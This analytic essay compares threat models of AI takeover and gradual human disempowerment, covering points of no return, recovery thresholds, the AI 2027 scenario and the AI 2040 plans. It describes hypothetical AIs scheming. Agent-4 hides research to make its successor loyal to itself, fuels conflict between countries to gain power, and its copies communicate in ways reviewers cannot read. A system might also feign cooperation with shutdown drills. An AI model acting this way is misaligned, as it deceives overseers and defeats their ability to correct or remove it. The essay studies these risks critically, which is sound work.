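Jedlička's main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. These are good evidence that people resist technologies that threaten their livelihoods, but they give less reason to think resistance works. The British government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and the authorities hanged some 60 to 70 of them, according to Macmillan's *Zooming In*, a textbook feature. The Luddites failed to prevent mechanisation, as Sherwood concludes in *Luddites Destroy Industrial Machines* (2023).

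Some evidence also suggests that threshing machines themselves led to unrest. More riots occurred where farmers had adopted them, but perhaps rebellious workers had given farmers more reason to buy them. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) describes research that found farmers bought more machines where the land suited wheat or where streams could drive the machinery. This suggests that they were responding to where the machines worked best rather than to troublesome workers.

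However, machines alone rarely provoked attacks. Griffin notes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that in many places labourers had lived with threshing machines for decades before they attacked them, and that the major waves of machine-breaking came during economic crises. The Luddites' aims were also narrower than their reputation suggests. When a group broke into a hosier's house near Nottingham in November 1811, they smashed the wide frames that let employers replace men with cheaper female labour, and left the standard frames alone. Earlier that year, a promise of higher pay had calmed the protests for a while.

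Some resistance did delay machines. Griffin reports that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of wide use there until the late 1780s, and that after attacks in Wiltshire in 1802, most clothiers did not adopt new finishing machines for several years. But Essex and East Anglia had mechanised their cloth industry less than Yorkshire had, and they lost almost all of it to Yorkshire. Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same to happen to those who opt out. A ten-year delay in one region would do little to stop superintelligence if companies elsewhere kept working on it, though the same delay in the United States and China could matter a great deal.

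The Swing riots also support Jedlička's view that small events can redirect a conflict. A Kent court gave the first machine-breakers only four days in jail, when it could have transported them to Australia for seven years. Labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as a vindication, and the protests spread. A harsher sentence might have kept the riots local, though harsh sentences had not always stopped earlier protests.

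Workers gained more power later, as industry grew. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* explains that industrialisation brought many workers together in cities, where strikes and protests were more effective, while states came to rely on ordinary people to pay taxes and fight wars. It argues that people who call AI a second industrial revolution misunderstand the change. If AI made workers and soldiers unnecessary, people who lost at first would probably not be in a stronger position later.

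Kulveit and colleagues add that AI-run security could stop protests and revolutions before they become dangerous. Jedlička criticises them for assuming this with little discussion, but the idea is plausible. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human supporters.

Present systems are less reliable than that. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a continual struggle in China over how much error the state can tolerate, since its systems may punish too many innocent people or miss too many opponents. Better AI would presumably make fewer of both mistakes, so they suggest a delay more than a permanent obstacle. Resistance would therefore have its best chance before governments can rely on AI for policing and war. The idea of a social singularity is useful here because people who act on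 what they expect might start resisting in time.

Speed is a problem for the rest of Jedlička's argument. He writes that his mechanisms may take years or decades. Children attached to AI companions need time to grow up and vote, and a political movement needs time to recruit. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within a year, most of these mechanisms would barely have begun. In the competing-AIs scenario, upheaval comes faster because governments and AI systems cause most of it.

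Conflict could also help an AI take over. Agent-4 spreads stories that set other countries against the United States, and supports criminals so that frightened governments will hand it more power. Jedlička mentions in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might predict social upheavals or trigger them.

### What the position predicts

If there are many branches and reversals, human control should sometimes increase again after a decline. A country might let AI decide who gets welfare payments, face a revolt, and return the decisions to officials for a generation. On the single-decision view, such an episode can be unimportant, and on the gradual view, competition should undo it before long. Countries with access to similar AI should also hand over different amounts of authority and stay different, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them in the same direction. Because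 people react to what they expect, some of the largest political shocks should follow frightening forecasts or demonstrations, even when AI has changed little in most people's lives.

Differences between countries are probably the easiest of these to check, because researchers could compare how much authority governments and companies give to AI. If very different political systems delegated the same decisions to AI within a few years of each other, that would be evidence against Jedlička's view.

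The position is also hard to refute for other reasons. Jedlička admits that the paper doesn't give a systematic procedure for building scenarios from its mechanisms, and it doesn't say when one mechanism would outweigh another. For example, members of a profession replaced by AI might strike, retrain or give up, and the paper gives no way to judge which is most likely. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, so even after thirty years of steady decline, someone could still say that the reversal was coming.

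## When loss of control becomes irreversible

The kind of reversal Jedlička expects must happen while people can still bring it about. Once they can't, the loss of control is permanent. The single-decision view holds that people lose this ability soon after one bad choice, while the gradual view holds that they lose it over years, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### The last chance comes before the takeover

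Kokotajlo's 2020 post gives several examples of a point of no return that comes well before any visible takeover. In one, a company has a superhuman AI that is still confined to the company's computers, and nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. They will release misaligned systems, and only another misaligned system would be strong enough to oppose those. AI might take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to prevent this, even though no AI has yet harmed anyone.

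In another example, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion. Powerful factions have used it so heavily that every issue has become tribal, and governments and companies no longer take any warning about AI seriously. No AI needs to have planned this for people to lose their chance to keep control, because they can no longer agree that there is a problem.

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that by the time robot armies are killing people, the chance to act has long gone, and the blame belongs to the earlier moment when things got out of control. He also expected failure to come before AI could defeat a united humanity, because a clean military victory is one of the harder ways for AI to win. Shulman replied that readers need to hear how the scenario ends as well as what mistake leads there, because a journalist had concluded from the essay that no violent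 takeover would happen.

These arguments imply that sudden takeovers are hard to date. The visible event may take a day, but the last chance to prevent it may have passed much earlier. In *AI 2027*, it passes more than two years before the killing starts. Slow losses of control are also hard to date, because there may be no single day on which people lost most of their influence. Kokotajlo allows that the loss may have begun years ago and still be going on.

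A slow process can still have a decisive moment. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history" as typical of the view that catastrophes are abrupt. But in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Ord includes climate change among his examples because its effects are so delayed that people could pass the point of no return long before the worst damage. For Ord, then, the decisive moment is when people can no longer prevent the harm, and that could happen in the middle of a century-long process.

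A point of no return also depends on who is trying to regain control and what means they have. An AI safety researcher whom no minister will listen to may have lost the ability to change the outcome, while a president who can close datacentres still has it. Two people with different actors in mind can therefore give different dates even if they agree about what AI will do. Nobody can observe the date directly, because it depends on what people could have done if they had tried.

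Uncertainty about when the point of no return will come matters for planning. Suppose AI will visibly take over in ten years unless someone prevents it, and the point of no return is equally likely to fall at any time before then. A law that takes six years to pass has only a 40% chance of passing in time, even though it would pass four years before the visible takeover.

### Two models with the same total risk

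Two simple models with invented numbers show how much depends on whether people lose control at a single fork or over many periods.

In the fork model, a company or government either races or slows down. It races with probability *q*, and the risk of catastrophe is *a* if it races and *b* if it slows down. The total risk is therefore *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If *q* is 60%, *a* is 70% and *b* is 20%, the total risk is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 50%. The decision's pivotality is *a* − *b*, which is 70% − 20% = 50 percentage points.

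In the gradual model, the world goes through *n* periods of perhaps a few years each, with a risk *h* in each one that people permanently lose control. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Ten periods with a risk of 6.7% each also give a total of 50%. Making one of the ten completely safe lowers the total by less than 4 percentage points, while halving the risk in all ten lowers it to about 29%.

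Suppose people can carry out only one of two plans. The first puts all their effort into the earliest decision. It guarantees that the company slows down in the fork model and makes the first period safe in the gradual model. The second is a slower programme, perhaps of training inspectors and keeping skilled staff. It halves the risk from the second period onward in the gradual model, but comes too late to help in the fork model.

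| | Risk in the fork model | Risk in the gradual model |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 50% | 50% |
| Everything on the first decision | 20% | 46% |
| Slower programme from the second period | 50% | 31% |

Two people who agree that the risk is 50% can therefore have good reasons to want opposite policies. They should also expect their estimates to change differently as events unfold. In the fork model, the result of the vote moves a well-informed observer's estimate from 50% to either 70% or 20%. In the gradual model, getting safely through the first period lowers the estimate only to about 46%.

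A single decision can still matter in the gradual model if its effects last long enough. A treaty that halved the risk in all ten periods would have a pivotality of about 21 points, even though no period is special. A dull rule about which jobs officials may delegate could easily outlast a dramatic vote. The model also treats the periods as independent. If the same unsolved alignment problem causes the danger in every period, solving it once would remove far more than 4 points.

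### When people can recover

In both models, a loss of control is permanent as soon as it happens, but many losses are not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that complex systems lose control of some of their parts all the time. It argues that people may recover from a loss caused by AI, but only if something at each level can absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. For example, a city whose AI traffic system fails needs police officers who can direct cars. If the city's leaders handle the failure badly, voters need to be able to replace them in an election.

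Suppose that people have a 5% chance of losing control in any year when they have it, and a 20% chance of regaining it in any year when they don't. In the long run they will be without control 5/(5 + 20) = 20% of the time, for about five years at a time. If the chance of regaining it falls to 5%, they will be without control half the time, and if it falls to 1%, 83% of the time. The chance of losing control is the same in all three cases, so someone who tracked only that chance would miss the deterioration.

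The chance of recovery may also fall the longer people are without control, because they become more dependent on the systems they want to remove. Suppose the chance is 20% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that people ever recover is then only about 35%, and nine-tenths of it comes in the first three years. Acting early therefore matters most in this example, even though recovery never becomes impossible.

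Dependence on AI can prevent recovery even when nobody has lost formal authority. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation may have the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, but find stopping it very hard because nothing else can do the work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutions can't rebuild the human abilities they have lost. Rebuilding would then cost so much, compared with using more capable AI, that no institution would rationally choose it. The threshold's position depends partly on how fast AI improves and how deeply institutions rely on it.

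In these cases people could still switch the AI off if they accepted the consequences. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a situation in which they could not, after delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would collectively be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want to go back.

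Being unwilling to switch off an AI is easier to reverse than being unable to. Governments have accepted enormous losses in wartime, and a frightening accident could persuade voters to accept them again. A country that refuses to switch off its AI this year may not have passed the point of no return, but it could lose the ability to switch it off while it waits.

### Thresholds and hysteresis

When a bus company raises its fares, some passengers buy cars. If the company later restores the old fares, most of those passengers won't come back, because they now own cars. This is an example of *hysteresis*, in which undoing a cause does not undo its effect. It often comes with a *threshold*, a level beyond which a system moves towards a different state and stays there.

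Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run its power grid without AI. While AI runs the grid, 50 of them retire each year and nobody replaces them. If the country removes the AI while at least 400 engineers remain, they can run the grid and teach newcomers, and their number grows by 50 a year until it is back to 1,000. If fewer than 400 remain, they are too busy running the grid to teach anyone, and their number keeps falling by 50 a year.

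If the country removes the AI after 11 years, it has 450 engineers and recovers fully in another 11 years. If it waits until year 13, it has 350, and seven years later it has none. The decline is equally slow throughout, but choosing between removal in year 11 and in year 13 has a pivotality of 100 points, while choosing between years 3 and 5 makes no difference to whether the country recovers. Residents would probably notice nothing unusual in either period, because the AI would be running the grid well.

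A slow process can therefore include a short period in which one decision matters enormously, so the gradual and single-decision views are more compatible than they first appear. Historians look for similar periods in past transitions and call them critical junctures. Unlike the vote in *AI 2027*, though, such a period may begin without any memo, leak or meeting to alert people to it.

By year 13, removing the AI is no longer enough. The country would also have to bring at least 50 engineers out of retirement or hire them from abroad, and hiring might be impossible if every other country had delegated its grid at the same time. It could also lower the threshold, perhaps by using simulators so that fewer teachers could train more people.

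*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically. In its model, people's capacity to adapt has a stable high level and a stable low level, with a threshold in between. Heavy use of AI that replaces human effort can push capacity below the threshold if it lasts long enough. Capacity then falls to zero even if people stop using AI altogether. The paper concludes that policies which only remove the AI can fail, and recommends measures that rebuild ability directly, such as apprenticeships and having doctors make their own diagnosis before they consult the AI.

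*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability alongside the share of work that people delegate to AI. In its strict version, capability that reaches zero stays there. A second version leaves people a small ability to learn, but getting halfway back still takes about 2,000 units of time, even if they give up AI completely. The model's formula implies that this would take twice as long if they kept delegating half their work. The paper compares the process to some organisms losing genes faster than chance mutations can restore them. The 2,000 figure depends heavily on how much ability to learn the model assumes people keep, so the comparison between the two versions is more informative than the number.

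These models show that such thresholds are possible, but provide much less information about where they would be. *Policy myopia* lists the position of its own threshold as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves the value of hers to other work. The simplest models also leave out some ways people can recover, such as relearning skills from books, recordings or an AI. With a trustworthy AI tutor, people might bring back a lost profession in a few years. But if a country is removing its AI because it suspects the system is misaligned, it can't safely use that system as a teacher.

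Shulman's view that halfway stages are unstable implies a threshold beyond which people can no longer use AI to undo their losses. He imagined one exception, in which AI takes over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army remain under human control, and both the AI-controlled and human-controlled states survive. In that case, there would be a separate point of no return for each country rather than one for the whole world.

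### Survival stories and accumulating harm

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to it.
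- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. For each story, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely it is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and then multiply the probabilities. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance of working gets a risk of 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets one in 10,000. Sceptics who use this method have to say which story they are relying on, and Cappelen and colleagues think nobody can reasonably be confident enough in these stories to rule out a significant risk.

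Dung and Mai (2025) point out that having several protections against unsafe AI helps much less if they tend to fail together. If a reckless race makes all four survival stories fail in half of all possible futures, and all four work in the other half, the risk is 50%, even though each story taken separately has a 50% chance of working. The method allows for this because each estimate assumes that the earlier stories have failed. Estimating the four separately and multiplying the results would wrongly give a risk of 6%.

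Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of personal autonomy as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. Humanity could count as surviving under an AI that governed the world permanently but left people free to run their private lives, though this would still be AI takeover. The paper's figures are therefore a poor guide to how likely people are to lose control for good.

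Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, objects that the model leaves out accumulative risk. In the model, the danger is over once one survival story comes true. But if AI causes harm by spreading through connected institutions and weakening them, a technical plateau would not end the danger, because much less capable systems could still cause that harm.

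Vredenburgh's main example is banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system kept absorbing shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. This is a problem for *AI Survival Stories*, which treats an AI accident as one of the most plausible ways to bring about a ban. If a system copes well with accidents until it is close to collapse, the accident that persuades people to support a ban may come too late.

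Vredenburgh also doubts that caution would lead officials to stop in time. The precautionary principle tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But if a 50% risk is spread evenly over 100 decisions to deploy AI, each decision carries a risk of about 0.7%, and its benefits may be large and obvious. An official who considers one decision at a time would approve all 100. If there is a threshold, one of the decisions crosses it, but an official who can't tell which one still sees a risk of 0.7% every time.

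In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say the model can include accumulative risk because it covers such a long time. If weak AI systems drove humanity extinct over several centuries, that would not count as a technical plateau. This saves the definition, but anyone who relies on a technical plateau must now believe both that AI will stay weak and that weak AI will do no lasting harm for thousands of years, which deserves a lower probability than the first claim alone.

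Part of their original argument already resembles the gradual model. They expect dangers and protections to grow at uneven rates, so even people who are usually safe will repeatedly go through periods when AI has gained an ability that nobody can yet control. If each period carried a 1% risk, the total risk over 100 of them would be about 63%.

Their answer on caution is stronger. Each year of AI development makes the next more likely because society comes to depend more on AI. Officials should therefore count those later risks in this year's decision, and impose a ban when the accumulated risk becomes too high, even if no single year caused it. Cappelen and colleagues accept that real governments would struggle to do this. They add that rapid automation might cause enough unrest to win support for a ban but would also make AI harder to remove, and they don't know which effect would be larger.

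### Signs that recovery is getting harder

The most direct test is to switch an AI system off. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a day each year and record how many patients the staff treat, how many mistakes they make and how long the ward takes to get back to normal. If the results get worse every year, recovery is getting harder, even if the hospital has never had a real failure. Vredenburgh recommends a similar test for society as a whole, modelled on the stress tests central banks have used since the financial crisis, though she says researchers still have to develop it. The time needed to get back to normal is especially important because systems close to a threshold often recover more slowly from small shocks.

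In the power grid example, the number of engineers falls for 12 years before it is too late. A government would have had plenty of warning if it had counted engineers instead of power cuts, which would have given none. Knowing how many trainees each remaining expert can teach would help even more, since the threshold depends on that.

Researchers could also follow organisations that try to stop relying on AI. If one city took six months to return welfare decisions to its officials, and a similar city that tried five years later gave up after three years, that would be evidence of growing dependence. If later attempts succeeded as easily as earlier ones, that would support Jedlička's view that people can still reverse course.

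*Policy myopia* warns of institutions that let people appeal against AI decisions but use other AI systems to hear the appeals. Almost no appeals succeed, yet the procedure reassures people enough for the institution to delegate even more. But a low success rate might also mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes. An inspector could tell the difference by secretly planting decisions known to be wrong and checking how many the appeals process corrects.

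These measures would give little warning of a sudden loss of control. A misaligned system might cooperate with every drill and resist only a real attempt to remove it. Better indicators of that danger are whether copies of the system exist outside its developer's control, how close competitors are to building their own, and whether people still have evidence about the system that it could not have altered. All of these can change within weeks, so an annual survey would probably miss the changes.

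## Which choices separate takeover from recovery

When the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* votes on Agent-4, people can still recover. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and some people keep control of AI, but only because seven more steps succeed after the vote.

### After the vote to slow down

The committee doesn't switch Agent-4 off straight away, because the people who want to race still have a lot of influence. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that let Agent-4's copies exchange thoughts in a form nobody could read. The copies now have to write to each other in English, and human staff and Agent-3 review as many of the messages as they can. If the copies developed a code that the reviewers missed, they could coordinate their answers before anyone questioned them. OpenBrain had also put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, so the company is trying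 to restrict a system that knows its defences very well.

OpenBrain also brings in outside researchers. About ten human alignment researchers had access to the project before the vote, and within a few months a few hundred do, including nearly everyone with experience in the field. Without them, the company would have to rely heavily on AI systems to judge other AI systems. But each newcomer could leak secrets, and China has already stolen one of OpenBrain's models.

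The researchers then look for proof of deception. They have one copy of Agent-4 continue designing its successor, show the work to another copy, and ask what looks suspicious. The copies can't confer, and after a few days their answers contradict each other. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work so that it could make the next system loyal to itself. If the questioning had found nothing, many people would have taken this as evidence that Agent-4 was innocent, while DeepCent continued to catch up. One committee member changing sides would have turned the 6–4 vote into a tie.

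With this proof, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which doesn't resist. Kokotajlo now considers this a flaw in the story. If Agent-4 had already copied itself to other servers, as in the scenario with competing AIs, shutting it down at OpenBrain would have started a conflict with the other copies.

OpenBrain goes back to Agent-3 and other older models. They aren't reliably aligned either, but people would probably catch them if they misbehaved. The researchers then build Safer-1, which is about as capable as Agent-3 and reasons in plain language that they can follow. They improve the design in stages, and by April 2028 they have Safer-4, an apparently aligned superintelligence. This approach fails if a model can write down innocent reasoning while it pursues a different goal, or if methods that work on Safer-1 stop working on its more capable successors.

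It is probably also the most optimistic step, because it gives the researchers only about six months to solve alignment. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo says it is absurd to expect a solution in three months and thinks it will probably take more than a year. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. Because a misaligned system can hide its failures, researchers can't simply test for problems and fix them one at a time.

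OpenBrain loses most of its lead by slowing down. To keep it ahead of DeepCent, the President uses emergency powers to close the most advanced projects at other American AI companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 20% to 50%. If a court blocked the order, the committee would face the choice between safety and speed again, with a smaller lead. The order also leaves no independent American project that could check OpenBrain's work.

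The last step is a settlement with China in the summer of 2028. China's own superintelligence is misaligned but less capable than Safer-4. It secretly betrays the Chinese government and agrees to cooperate in return for resources in distant space. People can't follow the negotiations well enough to check them, so the settlement protects humanity only if Safer-4 is aligned. If it isn't, two misaligned AIs have made a bargain at humanity's expense, much as happens in the race ending. If the talks collapse, both countries have superintelligent systems to design their weapons.

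The AI safety researcher Max Harms has criticised this ending for relying on optimistic luck. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi likens it to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. This fits the writers' remark that it was the harder ending to write. Humanity's survival depended on good luck in the seven steps after the vote as well as on the vote itself.

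### Who controls the AI afterwards

Even if all of this succeeds, somebody has to decide whose instructions Safer-4 follows. In November 2027, some people close to the project begin to imagine using it to take over the world. A few insiders could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve the company and the government. Nobody tries this, partly because the alignment team is watching for it. The Oversight Committee ends up with joint control.

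The committee uses its power fairly well. It releases the technology to the public, poverty and many diseases disappear, and the 2028 election is mostly fair. After that, *AI 2027* leaves it unclear whether democracy continues in any meaningful sense. The public has no way to find out whether the committee's members changed the AI's instructions to stay in charge forever, as some people in the story suspect, or gave up control voluntarily, as others believe.

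Ten people direct the AI, so this isn't AI takeover, but everyone else depends on their goodwill much as they would depend on an AI ruler's. Recovery therefore has degrees, which can be compared by who could remove the people in charge. Humanity as a whole has recovered very little control if nobody could remove the committee, and much more if voters and courts could. Its position is stronger still if several countries and companies have comparable AI, because then one captured government can't decide everything.

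The AI Futures Project expects something like the worst of these cases if companies race and alignment happens to work. A tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer them various ways to proceed, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

### The deal in Plan A

*AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, is a plan to avoid both AI takeover and rule by a small committee. In its scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

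In one scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028. In 2029 the new president proposes an end to the AI race, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten explains that the Chinese government shares the American government's fears of social disruption and loss of control, and that it gains from an enforced tie because it is behind.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal begins with things inspectors can count. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the owners of large datacentres and their suppliers publicly declare their main chip purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Companies may keep running existing models but can't train new ones. Most other countries then join the deal, forming the Consortium.

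Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments slow AI progress whenever they need longer to be confident that the next step is safe.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then spot unsafe methods or hidden loyalties.
- **Spread AI widely.** Because research is public and progress is slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
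- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal breaks down, the world should return roughly to where it was before.

The last principle is hard to satisfy because of the growing stock of chips that Tom Davidson called "dry tinder". Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox that if the race restarted after some years, companies might have 10 or even 100 times more computing power than when it stopped. The Consortium therefore prefers improvements from larger datacentres to improvements in algorithms, because people can switch off a datacentre but can't take back a published algorithm.

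The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new datacentres in Canada, where American forces could easily seize them, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where Chinese forces could do the same. If either country left, both would expect to lose the computing power they had built since the deal began.

In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. The safety of this pause depends mainly on containment. The AIs run inside heavily secured datacentres, AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and people investigate anything suspicious. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. The Consortium can extend the pause until alignment is solved.

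In Plan A, researchers believe by 2040 that they have solved alignment. Governments give aligned AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected leaders continue to make ordinary policy. People hand over more and more institutions and equipment until they can no longer shut the AIs down. So Plan A also has a point of no return, but governments choose to pass it after years of preparation.

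People's economic position changes long before then. Hamamoto reports that the share of people in work falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Every American adult receives a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 a year in 2032, rising to about $1 million by 2035. People outside the United States get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The plan describes this gap as a concession to political reality rather than a fair arrangement.

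Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence on the state. The scenario's safeguard is that many companies offer similar AI and everyone can see how they trained it, so no company gains the power to manipulate elections. This is a reasonable protection against a few firms dominating politics, but not against a government that no longer needs people's labour.

### Plans B, C, D and S

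The plan also describes what might happen if the president chose differently in 2029. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety. It merges the work of its leading companies into one project under the president's control and tells other countries to join or become adversaries. Those countries ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules, and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand over control to AI or to escalate towards war.

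Plan C is closest to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The leading American company gives up some of its lead to work on safety, without a deal with China. A variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Under Plan D, the companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Plan S halts progress at the frontier for at least several years.

Hamamoto collects the authors' estimates from a supplement to the plan. One author, Eli Lifland, estimated how well each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

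| Plan | Avoids takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend some of the lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Rodriguez and Cox put the likelihood of Plan A higher, at 5–20%, but their estimate includes anything like it. Kokotajlo told them that even under Plan A there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He also doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

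In the two endings of *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on the choice between racing and slowing down. In Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C reduces the risk of takeover by only 15 percentage points, and takeover remains more likely than not. The comparison is inexact because the committee has evidence against a particular system, while Lifland was judging whole strategies. Still, it suggests that a company that slows down alone is much less safe than the happier ending implies.

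By these figures, avoiding takeover often does not lead to a great future. If every great future is one without takeover, about 42% of the futures in which Plan A avoids takeover still fall short of great, as do half of those in which Plan C avoids it. Lifland sets a high standard for "great", so some of these futures may be fairly good, but others could easily include permanent rule by a few people.

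Plan C depends on how much of its lead a company would give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo once polled an audience of about 100 people on this by a show of hands, about 40% of them from leading AI companies. They typically expected that the first company to automate its AI research would be three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead. An informal poll isn't strong evidence, but a one-month slowdown would be far shorter than even the optimistic six months in *AI 2027*.

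### How the deal could decay

A president could make the right choice in 2029 and the deal could still collapse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the authors' own analysis gives the deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to expect trouble. Treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the two countries let the last one expire in 2026 after years of tension over Ukraine. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a system that needs a huge datacentre today might one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors couldn't find all of those.

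Cheating is another danger. By the plan's estimates, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. This gives the Consortium a rough deadline, which is one reason the plan allows AI to reach expert level in 2035 instead of stopping it earlier.

The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but think, for the same reason, that a full halt would be unstable. If the chance of breakdown were a constant 6% a year, a halt meant to last 25 years would have about an 80% chance of breaking down early. If chip-making had continued in the meantime, the race would then resume much faster. A halt that also closed chip factories would leave the world safer if it failed, but would be even harder to agree on.

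A deal could also weaken without anyone leaving it. In one episode of the plan, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. The method would be very valuable but would undermine the safety tests companies run before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban. If a few such disputes ended the other way, the treaty could stay in force but become largely useless.

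### Objections and replies

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, uses that episode to argue that the plan has no real procedure for settling disputes. Governments would put much of their economies within reach of a rival, and if bargaining failed, the only remedy would be to destroy the datacentres. The critique adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether someone has launched missiles, whereas experts would often disagree about whether an advance in AI was dangerous. Friedman thinks such exposed datacentres could also tempt a government to strike first.

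An AI Futures Project author replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present, and that the group would gladly adopt a better one. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers no deal. But Plan A's reversibility depends on the threat to the datacentres, so a government that triggered the threat by mistake, or for an unrelated reason, would damage the part of the plan that protects people if the plan fails.

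Another objection is that no deal could satisfy both countries. According to the critique, the United States is perhaps eight months ahead in AI models, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. If China doesn't expect to lose, it might not accept such intrusive inspections. Friedman argues that whatever would persuade China to sign, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, would make the deal unacceptable to the United States. The plan's author accepts that the argument for China's agreement would be much weaker if China caught up, but answers that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

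Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its side. He thinks the plan assumes that America could direct industry as China does, and that China would be as open to auditors as America is. He points out that much of the work on verification equipment hasn't started or is behind schedule. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. Both could be right, since engineers might build the equipment quickly if a government decided to pay for it.

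Kokotajlo agreed in an interview with Lawfare that the scenario assumes the United States adopts the plan. Objections about political feasibility are therefore consistent with the authors' low estimates. They are more damaging to the claim that China would respond as described, because the authors meant other countries to behave realistically.

Other critics worry about government power. Under Plan A, nearly all AI would run in datacentres that governments can monitor, and new advanced models that people can download and run themselves would be banned. According to the critique, the plan reserves only about a millionth as much computing power for use with a firm guarantee of privacy as for use without one. If people do most of their work with AI, this would let a government watch almost everything. The plan's author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under B, C or D, where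 fewer companies and countries have advanced AI, and that Plan A would still work with far more private use.

In the same discussion, a commenter argued that every plan of this kind has a close variant in which the people carrying it out also keep the power for themselves, and that they would have good reason to choose that variant. The reply was that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one global dictator. The author admitted that it would be very hard to resist AI's tendency to concentrate power. Publishing research helps by making secret loyalties harder to hide, but it can't force a government to respect its citizens' privacy.

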